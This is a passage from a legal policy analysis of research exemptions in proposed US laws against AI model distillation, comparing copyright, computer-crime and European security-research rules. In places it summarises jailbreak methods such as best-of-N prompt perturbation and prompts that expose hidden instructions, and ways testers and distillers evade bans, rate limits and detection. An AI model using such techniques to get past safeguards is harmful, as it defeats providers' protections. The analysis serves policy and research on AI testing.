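This was the most important of the changes for a false claimant. Under the 2015 wording, a hacker who broke into a server to get software automatically lost the exemption. Now the prosecutor or the victim has to bring a separate case under the law the hacker broke. In an AI exemption, the old wording would exclude distillers who paid with stolen cards, since card fraud is a crime. It might also exclude a suspended tester who opened a second account, if a court decided that this violated the anti-hacking statute.

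### The Justice Department's policy

The 2022 policy uses almost the same definition of good-faith security research, with some changes that matter for AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes research that promotes the security or safety of "devices, machines, or online services". The policy does not require the researcher to own a device or have the operator's permission. It fits hosted AI models best of the four American texts because they are online services.

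The conditions on purpose, harm and use of the findings remain. A copier who trains a model on the outputs fails at least the condition on use. In the announcement, the department also warns that claiming to do research is not a "free pass", giving the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners of the devices. It doesn't explain how prosecutors should tell a false claim from a true one, beyond advising them to consult its computer crime section. Prosecutors must consult that section before bringing any charge under the anti-hacking statute, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against its advice.

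Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge, whether or not the person was doing research. The policy therefore protects distillers who use ordinary accounts, even if they don't claim to be researchers. But if a provider withdraws permission and the person receives and understands a clear written demand to stop, the department will treat any later access as unauthorised. A banned distiller who returns then has a reason to claim to be doing research, and a banned security tester who returns also has to rely on the research clause.

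The policy protects only against federal criminal charges under one statute. It tells prosecutors they "should decline prosecution" of good-faith research, as Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) notes. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, and companies can still bring civil suits under the same statute. The policy is part of the Justice Manual, the department's internal handbook, which gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the policy as an important step but noted that it is "only an agreement" on the department's part. A later administration can withdraw it without Congress.

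The Librarian's exemption is firmer, because a defendant can rely on it in court, but it lifts only the ban on bypassing digital locks. A researcher could meet all its conditions and still face claims for breach of contract, trade secret theft or hacking. An employee who copied a weights file and called it safety research would gain little from either text, since prosecutors would charge trade secret theft, as they did with Linwei Ding.

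### European statutes

Some European countries have put similar protection for researchers into their criminal law, so a change of prosecutors can't remove it. Portugal did so in December 2025, when Decree-Law 125/2025 added an article to its cybercrime law. Under that article, people who break into a system without permission commit no crime if their only aim is to find flaws they didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them.

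The Portuguese conditions are much more specific than the American ones. Researchers may not seek any economic advantage from their research beyond their normal professional pay, which excludes someone who finds a flaw and then asks for money. They may do only what is necessary to identify the flaw, without disrupting the service or altering data. The law bans certain techniques, including phishing, password theft and installing malicious software. Researchers must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved and to the national cybersecurity centre. They must keep the data they obtained confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

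Belgium has protected uninvited security researchers since 2023, and its cybersecurity law of April 2024 contains the current conditions. Researchers need no permission, but they must act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm. They may go no further than is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw and report it. They must send the authorities a short report within 24 hours of discovering the flaw and a full one within 72 hours. They may not publish without the national cybersecurity authority's agreement. The law has no ban on profit like Portugal's and no ten-day deadline for deletion.

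The reporting duty would be the most useful of these conditions to borrow. A copier would have to give a public authority a dated account of its research, and a false account would be evidence against it later. However, a copier could report one real but trivial flaw and keep everything else it had collected.

The deletion rule works poorly for AI. A copier would have finished training long before any deadline, while the university group would have to destroy the rows that other researchers need to check its grading. It also isn't clear when the ten days would start, because a company rarely fixes a model's tendency to give misleading reasoning on a single day, the way it patches a program.

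Portugal's ban on profit would exclude commercial copiers if a court considered the company's gain as well as the engineer's salary. It would do less against a university that copied a model for a state, since the university would not need to profit from the copy.

### The 2024 petition for AI research

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office considered an exemption for AI testing. Jonathan Weiss had asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. Supporters, including the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. Kevin Klyman and other academics proposed calling the subject "trustworthiness". The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains why Register Shira Perlmutter recommended against the exemption.

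Weiss wanted the exemption to include measures against misuse, and stressed data privacy and cooperation with developers. The council's proposed wording borrowed from the security exemption and required researchers to act solely for good-faith trustworthiness research, on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. Supporters also said researchers limit harm through practices such as redacting dangerous outputs or publishing only a few examples. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of this kind of research.

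The opponents mainly worried that the exemption was too broad. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned of damage to "all software markets". The bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover any disc player containing AI, and called its stated purposes practically unlimited. A coalition of entertainment companies argued that users who got past the controls could do as they liked with creative works. It also thought the rulemaking was the wrong place to make new law on AI. None of the objections the Register recorded concerned a competitor copying a model.

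Perlmutter pointed out that an exemption for research with the company's permission would be unnecessary, because the testers were complaining about companies that forbid their research. She therefore considered a version without the permission clause, limited to hosted generative AI systems. She found that the research was probably fair use, if it needed that defence at all, but refused the exemption because section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers.

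To count as a digital lock, a measure must require a person to supply something, such as a password, and bypassing it means avoiding or disabling it. The supporters had described three barriers, and Perlmutter doubted that researchers were bypassing a lock at any of them:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a lock. But a suspended tester who opens a new account logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts that have considered the question have held that this isn't circumvention, even without permission. Hacking the login system would be.
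- **Rate limits.** These require users to hold back, not to supply anything. Waiting and trying again is compliance, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. On a thin record, rotating through internet addresses didn't appear to be circumvention either.
- **Safety guardrails.** An almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets past them, so they don't control access. The system handles a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

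The exemption's supporters had no example of someone who gave up a project for fear of section 1201. Gelei Deng and colleagues had cut back their tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because they risked suspension, but they didn't mention section 1201. Reid Southen, who was testing whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, opened two more accounts after a ban and finished the work. Perlmutter added that an exemption might do harm by implying that research outside its terms was illegal when it probably wasn't.

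The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but not entirely about jailbreaks. NTIA would count a jailbreak as bypassing a lock if a researcher used it to extract a model's hidden instructions, which developers train the model not to reveal. It also suggested reading "security flaw" in the existing exemption to include biased or infringing outputs. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change and partly because the condition about devices and permission would still exclude the testers.

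In her reply to NTIA, Perlmutter came closest to addressing the problem of false claims. She wrote that an exemption for using other people's servers without permission would be a dramatic expansion, and that she would have to consider the risk of abuse, the cost of running a model for uninvited users, and whether companies could go on offering free or cheap services. The Librarian adopted all her recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). Perlmutter had stressed that the refusals were not judgments on the merits of the research, and suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI.

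Perlmutter's reasoning also applies to copiers. If she is right, neither the proxy services' replacement accounts nor the prompts that exposed Claude's reasoning violated section 1201, and a distiller would have gained nothing from an exemption to it.

### The 2026–27 round

In its current review, the U.S. Copyright Office considered 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and issued a notice on October 28, 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Register intends to recommend renewing the security-research exemption in its current form, along with all but one of the others. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

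Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the Office wants new evidence on the exemption for repairing medical devices because Philips, the medical device makers' association AdvaMed and a group of entertainment trade associations opposed its renewal. The security exemption faced no comparable opposition. This is weak evidence that false research claims have caused little trouble under it, because an opponent with a good example would have had strong reason to use it.

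The Office has sorted the 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, together with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Gayed names six of them, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart TV software, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six concerns AI testing, and the Office doesn't mention it in its own summary of the round. Gayed quotes a remark in the notice that the exemption for academic text and data mining covers compiling AI training sets. Supporters of the ten classes must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22. Petitions closed in August, so unless one of the other four classes covers AI testing, testers will have no new exemption by this route before 2030.

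### The clauses applied to a closed model

Suppose that Congress banned unauthorised model extraction and borrowed these clauses for a research exemption. They would work roughly like this for people who can reach the model only by sending it queries:

| Clause | Source | Honest tester | Copier posing as a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully obtained copy or device | 1201(g), Librarian's exemption | Has neither, so fails unless an account counts | Same, and stolen cards or weights would fail in any case |
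| Permission of the owner or operator | 1201(j), Librarian's exemption | Protected only if the provider wants the test | Has to deceive the provider |
| Effort to get permission first | 1201(g) | Easy, but alerts the provider | Has to put a false story in writing |
| No more than necessary | 1201(g), Portugal, Belgium | Must justify the number of queries | Can't easily justify millions, but could justify a thousand |
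| Solely to test for security flaws | 1201(j), Librarian's exemption, 2022 policy | Studies of bias or reasoning may not count | Fails, but the queries don't reveal it |
| No violation of other laws | 1201(g) and (j), 2015 wording of the exemption | Risky if the tester has returned after a ban | Catches payment fraud and break-ins |
| Avoiding harm to individuals or the public | Librarian's exemption, 2022 policy | Usually easy, harder when testing for dangerous knowledge | Can argue that only the provider's business suffers |
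| Findings used primarily for security or safety | Librarian's exemption, 2022 policy | Easy to meet by reporting flaws | Fails if it mainly trains a model, but may pass if it also runs a real study |
| Findings kept so as not to help infringement | 1201(j), Librarian's exemption | No obstacle as written, but publishing data could be if the clause covered distillation | No obstacle as written, because outputs generally have no copyright |
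| Training or experience in the field | 1201(g), as a factor | Counts against independent testers | Passes, since its engineers are experts |
| Report to the owner or an authority | 1201(g) as a factor, Portugal, Belgium | Some paperwork | Can report a minor flaw and keep the rest |
| No profit beyond normal pay | Portugal | Excludes testers who work for bounties | Excludes companies, but not a state-backed university |
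| Deletion within ten days of a fix | Portugal | Loses the evidence for its findings | Trains first, then deletes |

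## Purpose requirements and who must prove them

A purpose requirement protects people based on why they acted. Drafters want one because a safety test and a distillation run can consist of the same queries. For the same reason, the requirement is hard to check, since the evidence of purpose is in the person's emails, plans and training logs. How well it works depends on how far the wording allows a second purpose, and on whether the researcher or the accuser must prove the purpose.

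### "Solely", "exclusively" and "primarily"

In ordinary English, someone who acts "solely" for research has no other purpose, while someone who acts "primarily" for research can have a large second purpose as long as research is the main one. The Librarian of Congress's security exemption applies "solely" to bypassing the access control and "primarily" to using the findings.

In American law, "exclusively" often means something looser than "solely". In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a case about a tax exemption for organisations that operate "exclusively" for purposes such as education, the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-educational purpose was enough to lose the exemption. Treasury regulations now allow charities other activities if these make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the whole. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats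 and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that would let AI companies share security information, adopts almost the same test, defining an exclusive purpose as one where "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes.

These tests depend on what share of the activity is research. A laboratory that sends 99,000 queries for a safety study and 1,000 for its product team probably passes an "exclusively" test. If the split is 70,000 to 30,000, it fails that test but passes a "primarily" test. Proportions don't help when the same queries serve both purposes, as when a company grades 10,000 answers for a safety study and then trains a model on all of them.

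Suppose an AI company sends a competitor's model 20,000 prompts to find out how easily it helps with weapons, and publishes the failure rate. Its engineers notice that the competitor's model refuses dangerous requests more helpfully than their own, and they rewrite their training guidelines to match. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but each had the other's permission.

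A "solely" requirement could exclude the company if it expected to learn something useful, as any company would. "Primarily" would protect it, and "exclusively" probably would too if the lessons were a small by-product. Protection seems right because the public gets a real safety result and the company took only ideas that any attentive customer could have picked up.

Suppose the company also trains its own model on the 20,000 answers. It has then distilled the competitor's model, but a "primarily" requirement may still protect it, because the study was real and may have taken far more staff time than the training. A "solely" or "exclusively" requirement would exclude the company only if someone could show that it already planned the training when it collected the answers. The company could say that an engineer had the idea a month later, so the requirement also has to cover later use of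 the answers.

Company funding for academic research raises the separate question of whose purpose counts. Suppose a rival AI company pays for the university group's study of a closed model's reasoning. The professor wants to know the result, publish it and win the next grant. The company may want to fund good science, embarrass a competitor or obtain a thousand worked examples.

A strict reading could exclude the professor even if the company did nothing wrong. Patent law has a narrow exception for experiments, and Duke University relied on it when John Madey, who had run a laboratory there, sued over equipment covered by his patents. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the exception does not cover research that furthers an institution's legitimate business. A university's business includes educating students and attracting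 grants, so almost no academic research would qualify.

A "primarily" test has the opposite weakness. A company could pay for an honest study and have the university send it the model's answers, and the professor's main purpose would still be research. A better rule would ignore ordinary academic rewards (salaries, grants and publications). It would attribute the funder's purpose to the study if the funder chose the questions or receives the answers before the public does. This rule would still miss a funder who waits for publication.

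| Case | "Solely" | "Exclusively", with an insubstantial part allowed | "Primarily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival publishes a safety study and learns general lessons | Doubtful | Probably protected | Protected |
| Rival publishes the study and trains on the answers | Excluded if it planned this from the start | Excluded if it planned this from the start | May be protected |
| Academic with a company grant and no conditions | Protected unless a court reads it very strictly | Protected | Protected |
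| Academic who agrees to give the funder answers for training | Excluded | Probably excluded | May be protected |

### Purpose as part of the wrong

The security-research exemptions use purpose to excuse conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. The two main distillation bills in Congress make purpose part of the wrong itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also involve at least one of three forms of wrongdoing:

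- getting round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model

The government can infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of queries. Both bills cover only foreign persons, but a foreigner from any country can qualify by carrying out an attack.

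Under this definition, the university group needs no exemption. It collects answers to grade them and trains no model, so it isn't carrying out a model extraction attack, even if it returned under a new account after a ban. But officials could infer the wrong purpose from a large, concentrated set of queries.

The purpose element gives less protection to researchers who train models. Muennighoff's group collected Gemini's answers to train another model, which meets the element exactly. A foreign group that did the same in breach of a provider's terms would fit the whole definition, whatever its scientific question. The bills do not require training to be the sole or main purpose, so collecting answers partly for safety research and partly for training seems to meet the purpose element too.

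The word "improve" creates uncertainty for a company that tests a competitor's model and learns from it. The company that rewrote its guidelines, for example, improved its own model after studying a competitor's. Its best defense is that it extracted observations rather than capabilities, but neither bill defines "capabilities".

The definition fits weight theft badly. The findings in H.R. 8283 list weights among the capabilities that foreign companies acquire, but a thief who runs stolen weights unchanged hasn't obviously trained or improved another model. The bill also ties its three forms of wrongdoing to "such querying", and a thief who copies a file sends no queries. A research clause in this bill would therefore give little protection to an insider who stole weights.

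The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252) has a nearly identical definition. It replaces "where such querying" with "if such extraction", which fits a little better with methods other than sending prompts. The Senate bill counts only terms set by the model's owner, while the House bill also includes terms set by an authorised provider, such as a cloud company that sells access to the model.

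### Why the owner's consent is not a research exemption

Both bills' definitions of an attack exclude model training that complies with the terms governing the model or is "within a permitted exception or the express authorization of the owner".

The owner writes the terms and grants the authorisation, so an exemption that depends on either lets the owner decide which research is lawful. It could approve a friendly laboratory and refuse one that had embarrassed it. Perlmutter rejected a permission-based exemption for the same reason in the 2024 copyright review.

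"Permitted exception" might offer more, but neither bill defines it. Read narrowly, it means exceptions the owner has written into its terms, such as a programme for academics. It could arguably also include exceptions in other laws, because courts try to give every phrase its own meaning and the rest of the exclusion already covers the owner's terms and authorisation. On that wider reading, Congress could create a research exemption in another law that would apply under these bills without amending them. No such exemption currently exists for closed models.

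Supporters regard owner consent as enough. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from a foreign policy advocacy group, calls distillation with the owner's approval a legitimate research method and credits the bill with separating it from theft. Both bills include the same position in their findings. In *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, the four sponsors talk about China, national security and stolen intellectual property, and none mentions independent researchers.

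The best argument for their position is that testers who only grade answers already fall outside the definition, so only people who train models need the exclusion, and they are the most likely to harm the owner. But this holds only if officials correctly identify who is training. The exclusion covers only "model training activities", so a tester wrongly accused of distillation can't use it and has to persuade officials that no training took place.

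In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the House bill but wants Congress to add explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. She also objects to making federal sanctions depend on terms of service, because these are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. She would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities.

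Requiring fraud as well as extraction would protect a foreign academic who trained a small model under their own name. But it would miss SenseTime's purchase of transcripts, as would any rule aimed at false identities. Maldonado's safe harbours would need more work, because she doesn't explain how to tell legitimate testing from illegitimate testing, and a copier would also describe its work as legitimate.

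### The progress of the bills

H.R. 8283 has not become law. In June 2026 its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, filed an amendment to attach it to the annual defence bill. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), kept H.R. 8283's original definition of an attack and its exclusion, but put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. Filing the amendment did not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee selects which amendments reach the floor.

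House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed the defence bill. On August 5, four senators introduced the BLADE Act, which went to the Senate banking committee (GovInfo, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026). On November 15, Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass H.R. 8283 (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

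### A purpose test for AI companies

Other proposals would give AI companies themselves a purpose-based exemption from antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking when they exchange information or agree to hold back products. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that this risk has kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

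In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the defence bill, with an exemption protecting companies that exchange information about certain AI security risks "in good faith exclusively" for a security purpose. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill, S. 5105, and Latta introduced a companion in the House, H.R. 9914. The risks they cover include theft of a model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and loss of control over an AI system. The Senate text also names distillation by those countries.

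Both proposals allow other purposes to play an insubstantial part, but Latta's amendment applies this test to how companies use the information they exchange, while the Senate bill applies it to the action the company took. Latta's version would be the safer model for a research exemption, because someone posing as a researcher can collect answers for a study and misuse them afterwards. The Senate bill closes much of this gap with a separate clause, also found in Latta's amendment, that requires a company receiving information to use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

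Companies must give the government advance written notice only if they plan to jointly delay or limit the development or release of AI, and the notice must describe the risk and the restriction. Latta's amendment sends the notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, while the Senate bill sends it only to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes the duty more broadly, as notice before "any coordinated action", but companies could exchange information without giving notice.

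If companies shared details of accounts they suspected of distillation, an honest tester whom one company had wrongly flagged might lose access to several models, and no agency would have received notice. The Senate bill does not protect boycotts, but a tester would find it hard to prove that one had occurred.

Companies that claim the exemption must show that their good faith and exclusive purpose are more likely than not. The proposals differ on who can take the protection away. Under Latta's amendment, the exemption does not apply if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive. The Senate bill drops that power but lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop the companies. If the companies have proved their purpose, the Attorney General must show that their actions are likely to increase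 AI security risks overall.

The Just Security article argues that these safeguards make abuse for anticompetitive ends highly unlikely. It was written by people who helped develop the idea through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. Their confidence is more reasonable for large AI companies than for people who test the models, because the companies have lawyers who can set up controls and keep the records needed in court.

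### Copying to compete in chip design

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which protects the layouts of computer chips (called "mask works" in the statute), already lets competitors copy a layout to study it and then sell a chip based on what they learned. Under 17 U.S.C. 906, the copying must be "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" the layout's concepts, circuitry or organisation, and the layout of the new chip must be original.

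This directly addresses the problem of the rival that tests and learns. "Solely" applies to the copying, and commercial use of the lessons is separately lawful. A competitor can intend to make money, but it has to produce an original chip.

Congress still needed a way to tell analysis from piracy, and the legislative history relies heavily on records for this. According to that history, an engineer who had really studied a chip would have what lawyers call a paper trail, such as circuit diagrams, trial layouts and computer simulations showing the work, while a pirate would have none.

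*Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* tested that expectation. Brooktree made chips for colour computer displays, and AMD studied them and sold compatible chips. The dispute was mainly over a ten-transistor memory cell that was repeated thousands of times and took up most of the chip's area. AMD had a substantial paper trail and pointed to years of work and millions of dollars in spending.

Brooktree argued that the paper trail recorded AMD's failed attempts at other designs, and that AMD's engineers adopted the arrangement of Brooktree's cell once they worked it out. The jury found for Brooktree, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict in 1992. AMD's records of real effort were evidence that it had done its own engineering, but the jury did not have to accept that conclusion, because it could compare the two chips.

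Someone falsely claiming to do research could produce a paper trail even more easily in AI. Any company that builds models has logs of thousands of experiments, most of them unrelated to any model it copied. It could also run a real safety study to support its claim. The jury in *Brooktree* could reliably check the records against the layouts, but comparing a distilled student's weights with its teacher's would reveal little because the two sets of weights are different.

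Comparing the models' behavior, as Hasan did, is possible but less reliable, since two models can behave alike just because they learned from the same public text. Courts have decided very few cases under the 1984 Act, so there is little experience of how its test works, even for chips.

The structure of section 906 would still be useful. An AI version could let a competitor query a model, study the answers and build on the ideas, but not put the answers into a training set. The competitor would then have to show what it did with the answers, which is a narrower question than why it wanted them.

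### Who has to prove the purpose

Congress can make copying an element of the wrong, so that the accuser must prove the defendant collected answers to train a model, or it can make research a defence, which the defendant must prove.

In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden of proof must show that its account is more likely than not. If the judge thinks research and copying are equally likely, the accuser loses when copying is an element of the claim, and the defendant loses when research is a defence. The burden makes no difference when the evidence is clear. But evenly balanced cases may be common here, because a provider can see the queries but not what anyone did with the answers.

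Who must prove purpose matters more in a criminal case. Prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, but under *Patterson v. New York* (1977) a legislature may require the defendant to prove a separate defence. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that the defendant was copying and a 30% chance that it was research. If copying is an element, the jury should acquit, because 70% leaves a reasonable doubt. If research is a defence and the defendant must prove it was more likely than not, the defence fails.

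Making purpose an element risks sheltering a copier who can point to a plausible study, while making research a defence risks punishing an honest tester who kept poor records. An independent tester who worked alone from a personal account may have no written plan, ethics approval or colleague who can confirm what the model's answers were for, whereas a company that planned a false research claim in advance would have all three.

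The cost of litigation makes the second error worse. If copying is an element of the claim, a judge can dismiss a lawsuit early when the provider has alleged nothing that suggests training. If research is a defence, the provider can often avoid early dismissal by alleging many queries and a breach of its terms, and the researcher then has to hand over documents and pay lawyers before anyone considers the defence. A tester might win two years later and still regret having done the study. Universities that expect this may refuse to approve such work.

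When a statute doesn't say who must prove that an exemption applies, the person relying on it usually has to. The Supreme Court applied this rule to pension law in *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025) because Congress had written the exemptions separately from the prohibition. The Court acknowledged the concern that this would let weak lawsuits survive longer. A statute meant to protect AI testers would therefore have to place the burden of proof on the provider explicitly, or make the lack of a research purpose part of the definition of the wrong.

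H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act do the latter, since the purpose of training another model is part of their definition. This would favour the accused in a trial, but neither bill starts with one. Government agencies assess who has carried out attacks, infer the purpose from the circumstances and put names on a public list, which can lead to sanctions. The bills do not set a standard of proof for the assessment. A wrongly listed laboratory would have to challenge the decision afterwards, possibly without seeing the evidence. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing. The laboratory would then at least know what it had to answer.

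The strongest reason for putting the burden of proof on the researcher is that the researcher has the evidence. Only the person who collected a model's answers knows whether they ended up in a training set, and a provider that had to prove this without the logs would often fail, even against someone who did copy the model. This applies far more to a rival company than to a single academic, because the company has training logs to show and the academic may never have trained anything.

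Congress could split the burden of proof. A researcher would first have to produce evidence such as a research plan written before the queries, a list of funders and an account of where the answers went. The provider would then have to prove that the account was false. Honest testers could easily meet the first requirement if they knew about it in advance, and a university could do the paperwork for its staff. A copier could also meet it by leaving the training run out of its account, but the provider might be able to disprove that account with a leaked log or a former employee's testimony. The provider would be much less likely to get such evidence if the company's logs and staff were in China.

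## Whether usage records can tell testing from distillation

A provider that suspects someone of distilling its model usually has only usage records to go on: which account sent which prompts, when, from what internet address and with whose payment card. Both distillation bills would let officials infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances like these. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, H.R. 8283, as introduced, and the U.S. Senate bill, the BLADE Act, list the same four:

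- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries
- the concentration of queries on specific abilities
- the coordinated use of several accounts
- a correlation between the queries and the development timeline of another model

Officials would judge by the "totality of circumstances". The list of factors is open-ended, so they could also consider a published paper or a dated research plan, but neither bill requires them to. Every listed factor counts against the accused, and the bills don't state how much is enough. A large safety evaluation could easily match most of the list.

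### Volume

Safety testers send many queries because the failures they look for can be rare. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts. A model with millions of users could fail in the same way many times a day.

Some attack methods need far more queries. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which John Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024, a program repeats a harmful request with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until one version gets past the model's safeguards. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, or up to 1.59 million queries to a single model. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, people made about 1.8 million attempts to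 get 22 models to break their rules, an average of about 82,000 per model.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also require many requests because each step is usually a separate one. An evaluation with 500 tasks, 50 steps per task and five repeats takes 125,000 requests.

The smallest campaigns that companies have reported are about that size. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three that Anthropic described in February 2026, involved just over 150,000 exchanges. Useful training sets can be much smaller. Muennighoff's final set had 1,000 examples, and in 2025 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported large gains in maths with 817 examples.

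| Activity | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong training set | 817 examples | Training |
| Muennighoff's final training set | 1,000 examples | Training |
| The university group's study (hypothetical) | 1,000 queries | Testing |
| Jiang's distillation experiment | 10,000 queries | Training |
| Everything Muennighoff's group collected from Gemini | 59,029 queries | Training |
| Gray Swan contest, average per model | About 82,000 attempts | Testing |
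| Attack on Gemini cited by Google | 100,000 queries | Distillation, according to Google |
| Agent evaluation (hypothetical) | 125,000 requests | Testing |
| DeepSeek's campaign, reported in February | Over 150,000 exchanges | Distillation, according to Anthropic |
| Best-of-N jailbreaking, per model | Up to 1.59 million queries | Testing |
| Alibaba's campaign, reported in September | Over 151 million exchanges | Distillation, according to Anthropic |

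Testing and distillation can both use anywhere from about a thousand queries to more than a million. In the tens of millions, volume alone becomes good evidence of distillation, because an honest evaluation would rarely need so many.

The length of the answers may be a better guide than the number of queries. The 16 million exchanges reported in February contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. A model that refuses a harmful request typically replies with a sentence or two, which is of little use for training. Counting output tokens would therefore clear many red-teamers who would look suspicious if only their queries were counted. It wouldn't help people who test reasoning or coding, since they need long answers too.

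### What this means for a cap on queries

A cap on exempt queries would work against the largest distillation campaigns but do little against small ones. If an exemption covered up to 100,000 queries a year, neither DeepSeek's campaign nor Alibaba's larger one could pass as exempt research. But Muennighoff's group could have collected all its Gemini answers well within the cap, while the best-of-N researchers could have exceeded it by testing one model. Blocking the smallest useful training sets would require a cap below about 800 queries, which would end most serious testing.

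Still, a copier who stays under a generous cap gets much less. Muennighoff's thousand examples didn't give the student model the rest of Gemini's abilities, and Alibaba probably wouldn't have run 151 million exchanges if a thousand had been enough. A generous cap may therefore be worth having, even though it can't be expected to stop a company that wants one particular ability.

The cap would also have to apply to each person or organisation, not each account. The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, so the average account sent about 670 exchanges, fewer than the university group needs. A limit on each account would have restricted the university group, while the copiers could have got around it by opening more accounts.

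### Concentration on particular abilities

Ordinary customers ask a model about all sorts of things, so a long run of queries about one ability stands out. Anthropic cites a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

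Like distillation, an evaluation consists of many similar prompts about one ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists the abilities that people copying a model usually want: mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, work with images and other media, and general reasoning. It warns that distilled scientific reasoning could bear on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that distilled coding ability could increase the risk of cyberattacks. Safety testers concentrate on the same abilities because of these dangers. A group testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen will ask it almost only biology questions.

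A post on DEV Community, a site where programmers share advice, suggests looking for prompts that cover an ability systematically instead of resembling the traffic of a working product. That may distinguish a distiller from a company running a customer-service bot, but it won't distinguish one from a tester, because a good benchmark is also supposed to cover its subject systematically. The post lists evaluation, benchmarking and red-teaming as sources of false alarms.

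The wording of the prompts could help more. Someone measuring a failure rate asks the same question dozens of times, whereas a distiller gains little from near-duplicates and wants varied, difficult questions. Many safety tests also consist of requests the model should refuse. But a distiller who knew that investigators looked for these features could easily add some repeated questions and harmful requests. A tester who asked 1,000 different hard questions once each, as the university group did, would still look like a distiller.

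### Coordinated accounts

Coordinated accounts are stronger evidence of distillation, because honest testers have less use for them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection. A research group is unlikely to need thousands of accounts under false names.

Smaller-scale coordination is common in honest work. Students in one laboratory may each use their own account to run part of the same study. Evaluators with a deadline may use several accounts to get around per-account rate limits. In a red-teaming contest, hundreds of people may attack the same model in the same week. DeepSeek's accounts were suspicious because of their false identities, which the bills' definition of an attack covers separately. Treating coordination as evidence of purpose would count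 against the students even if they all signed up under their own names.

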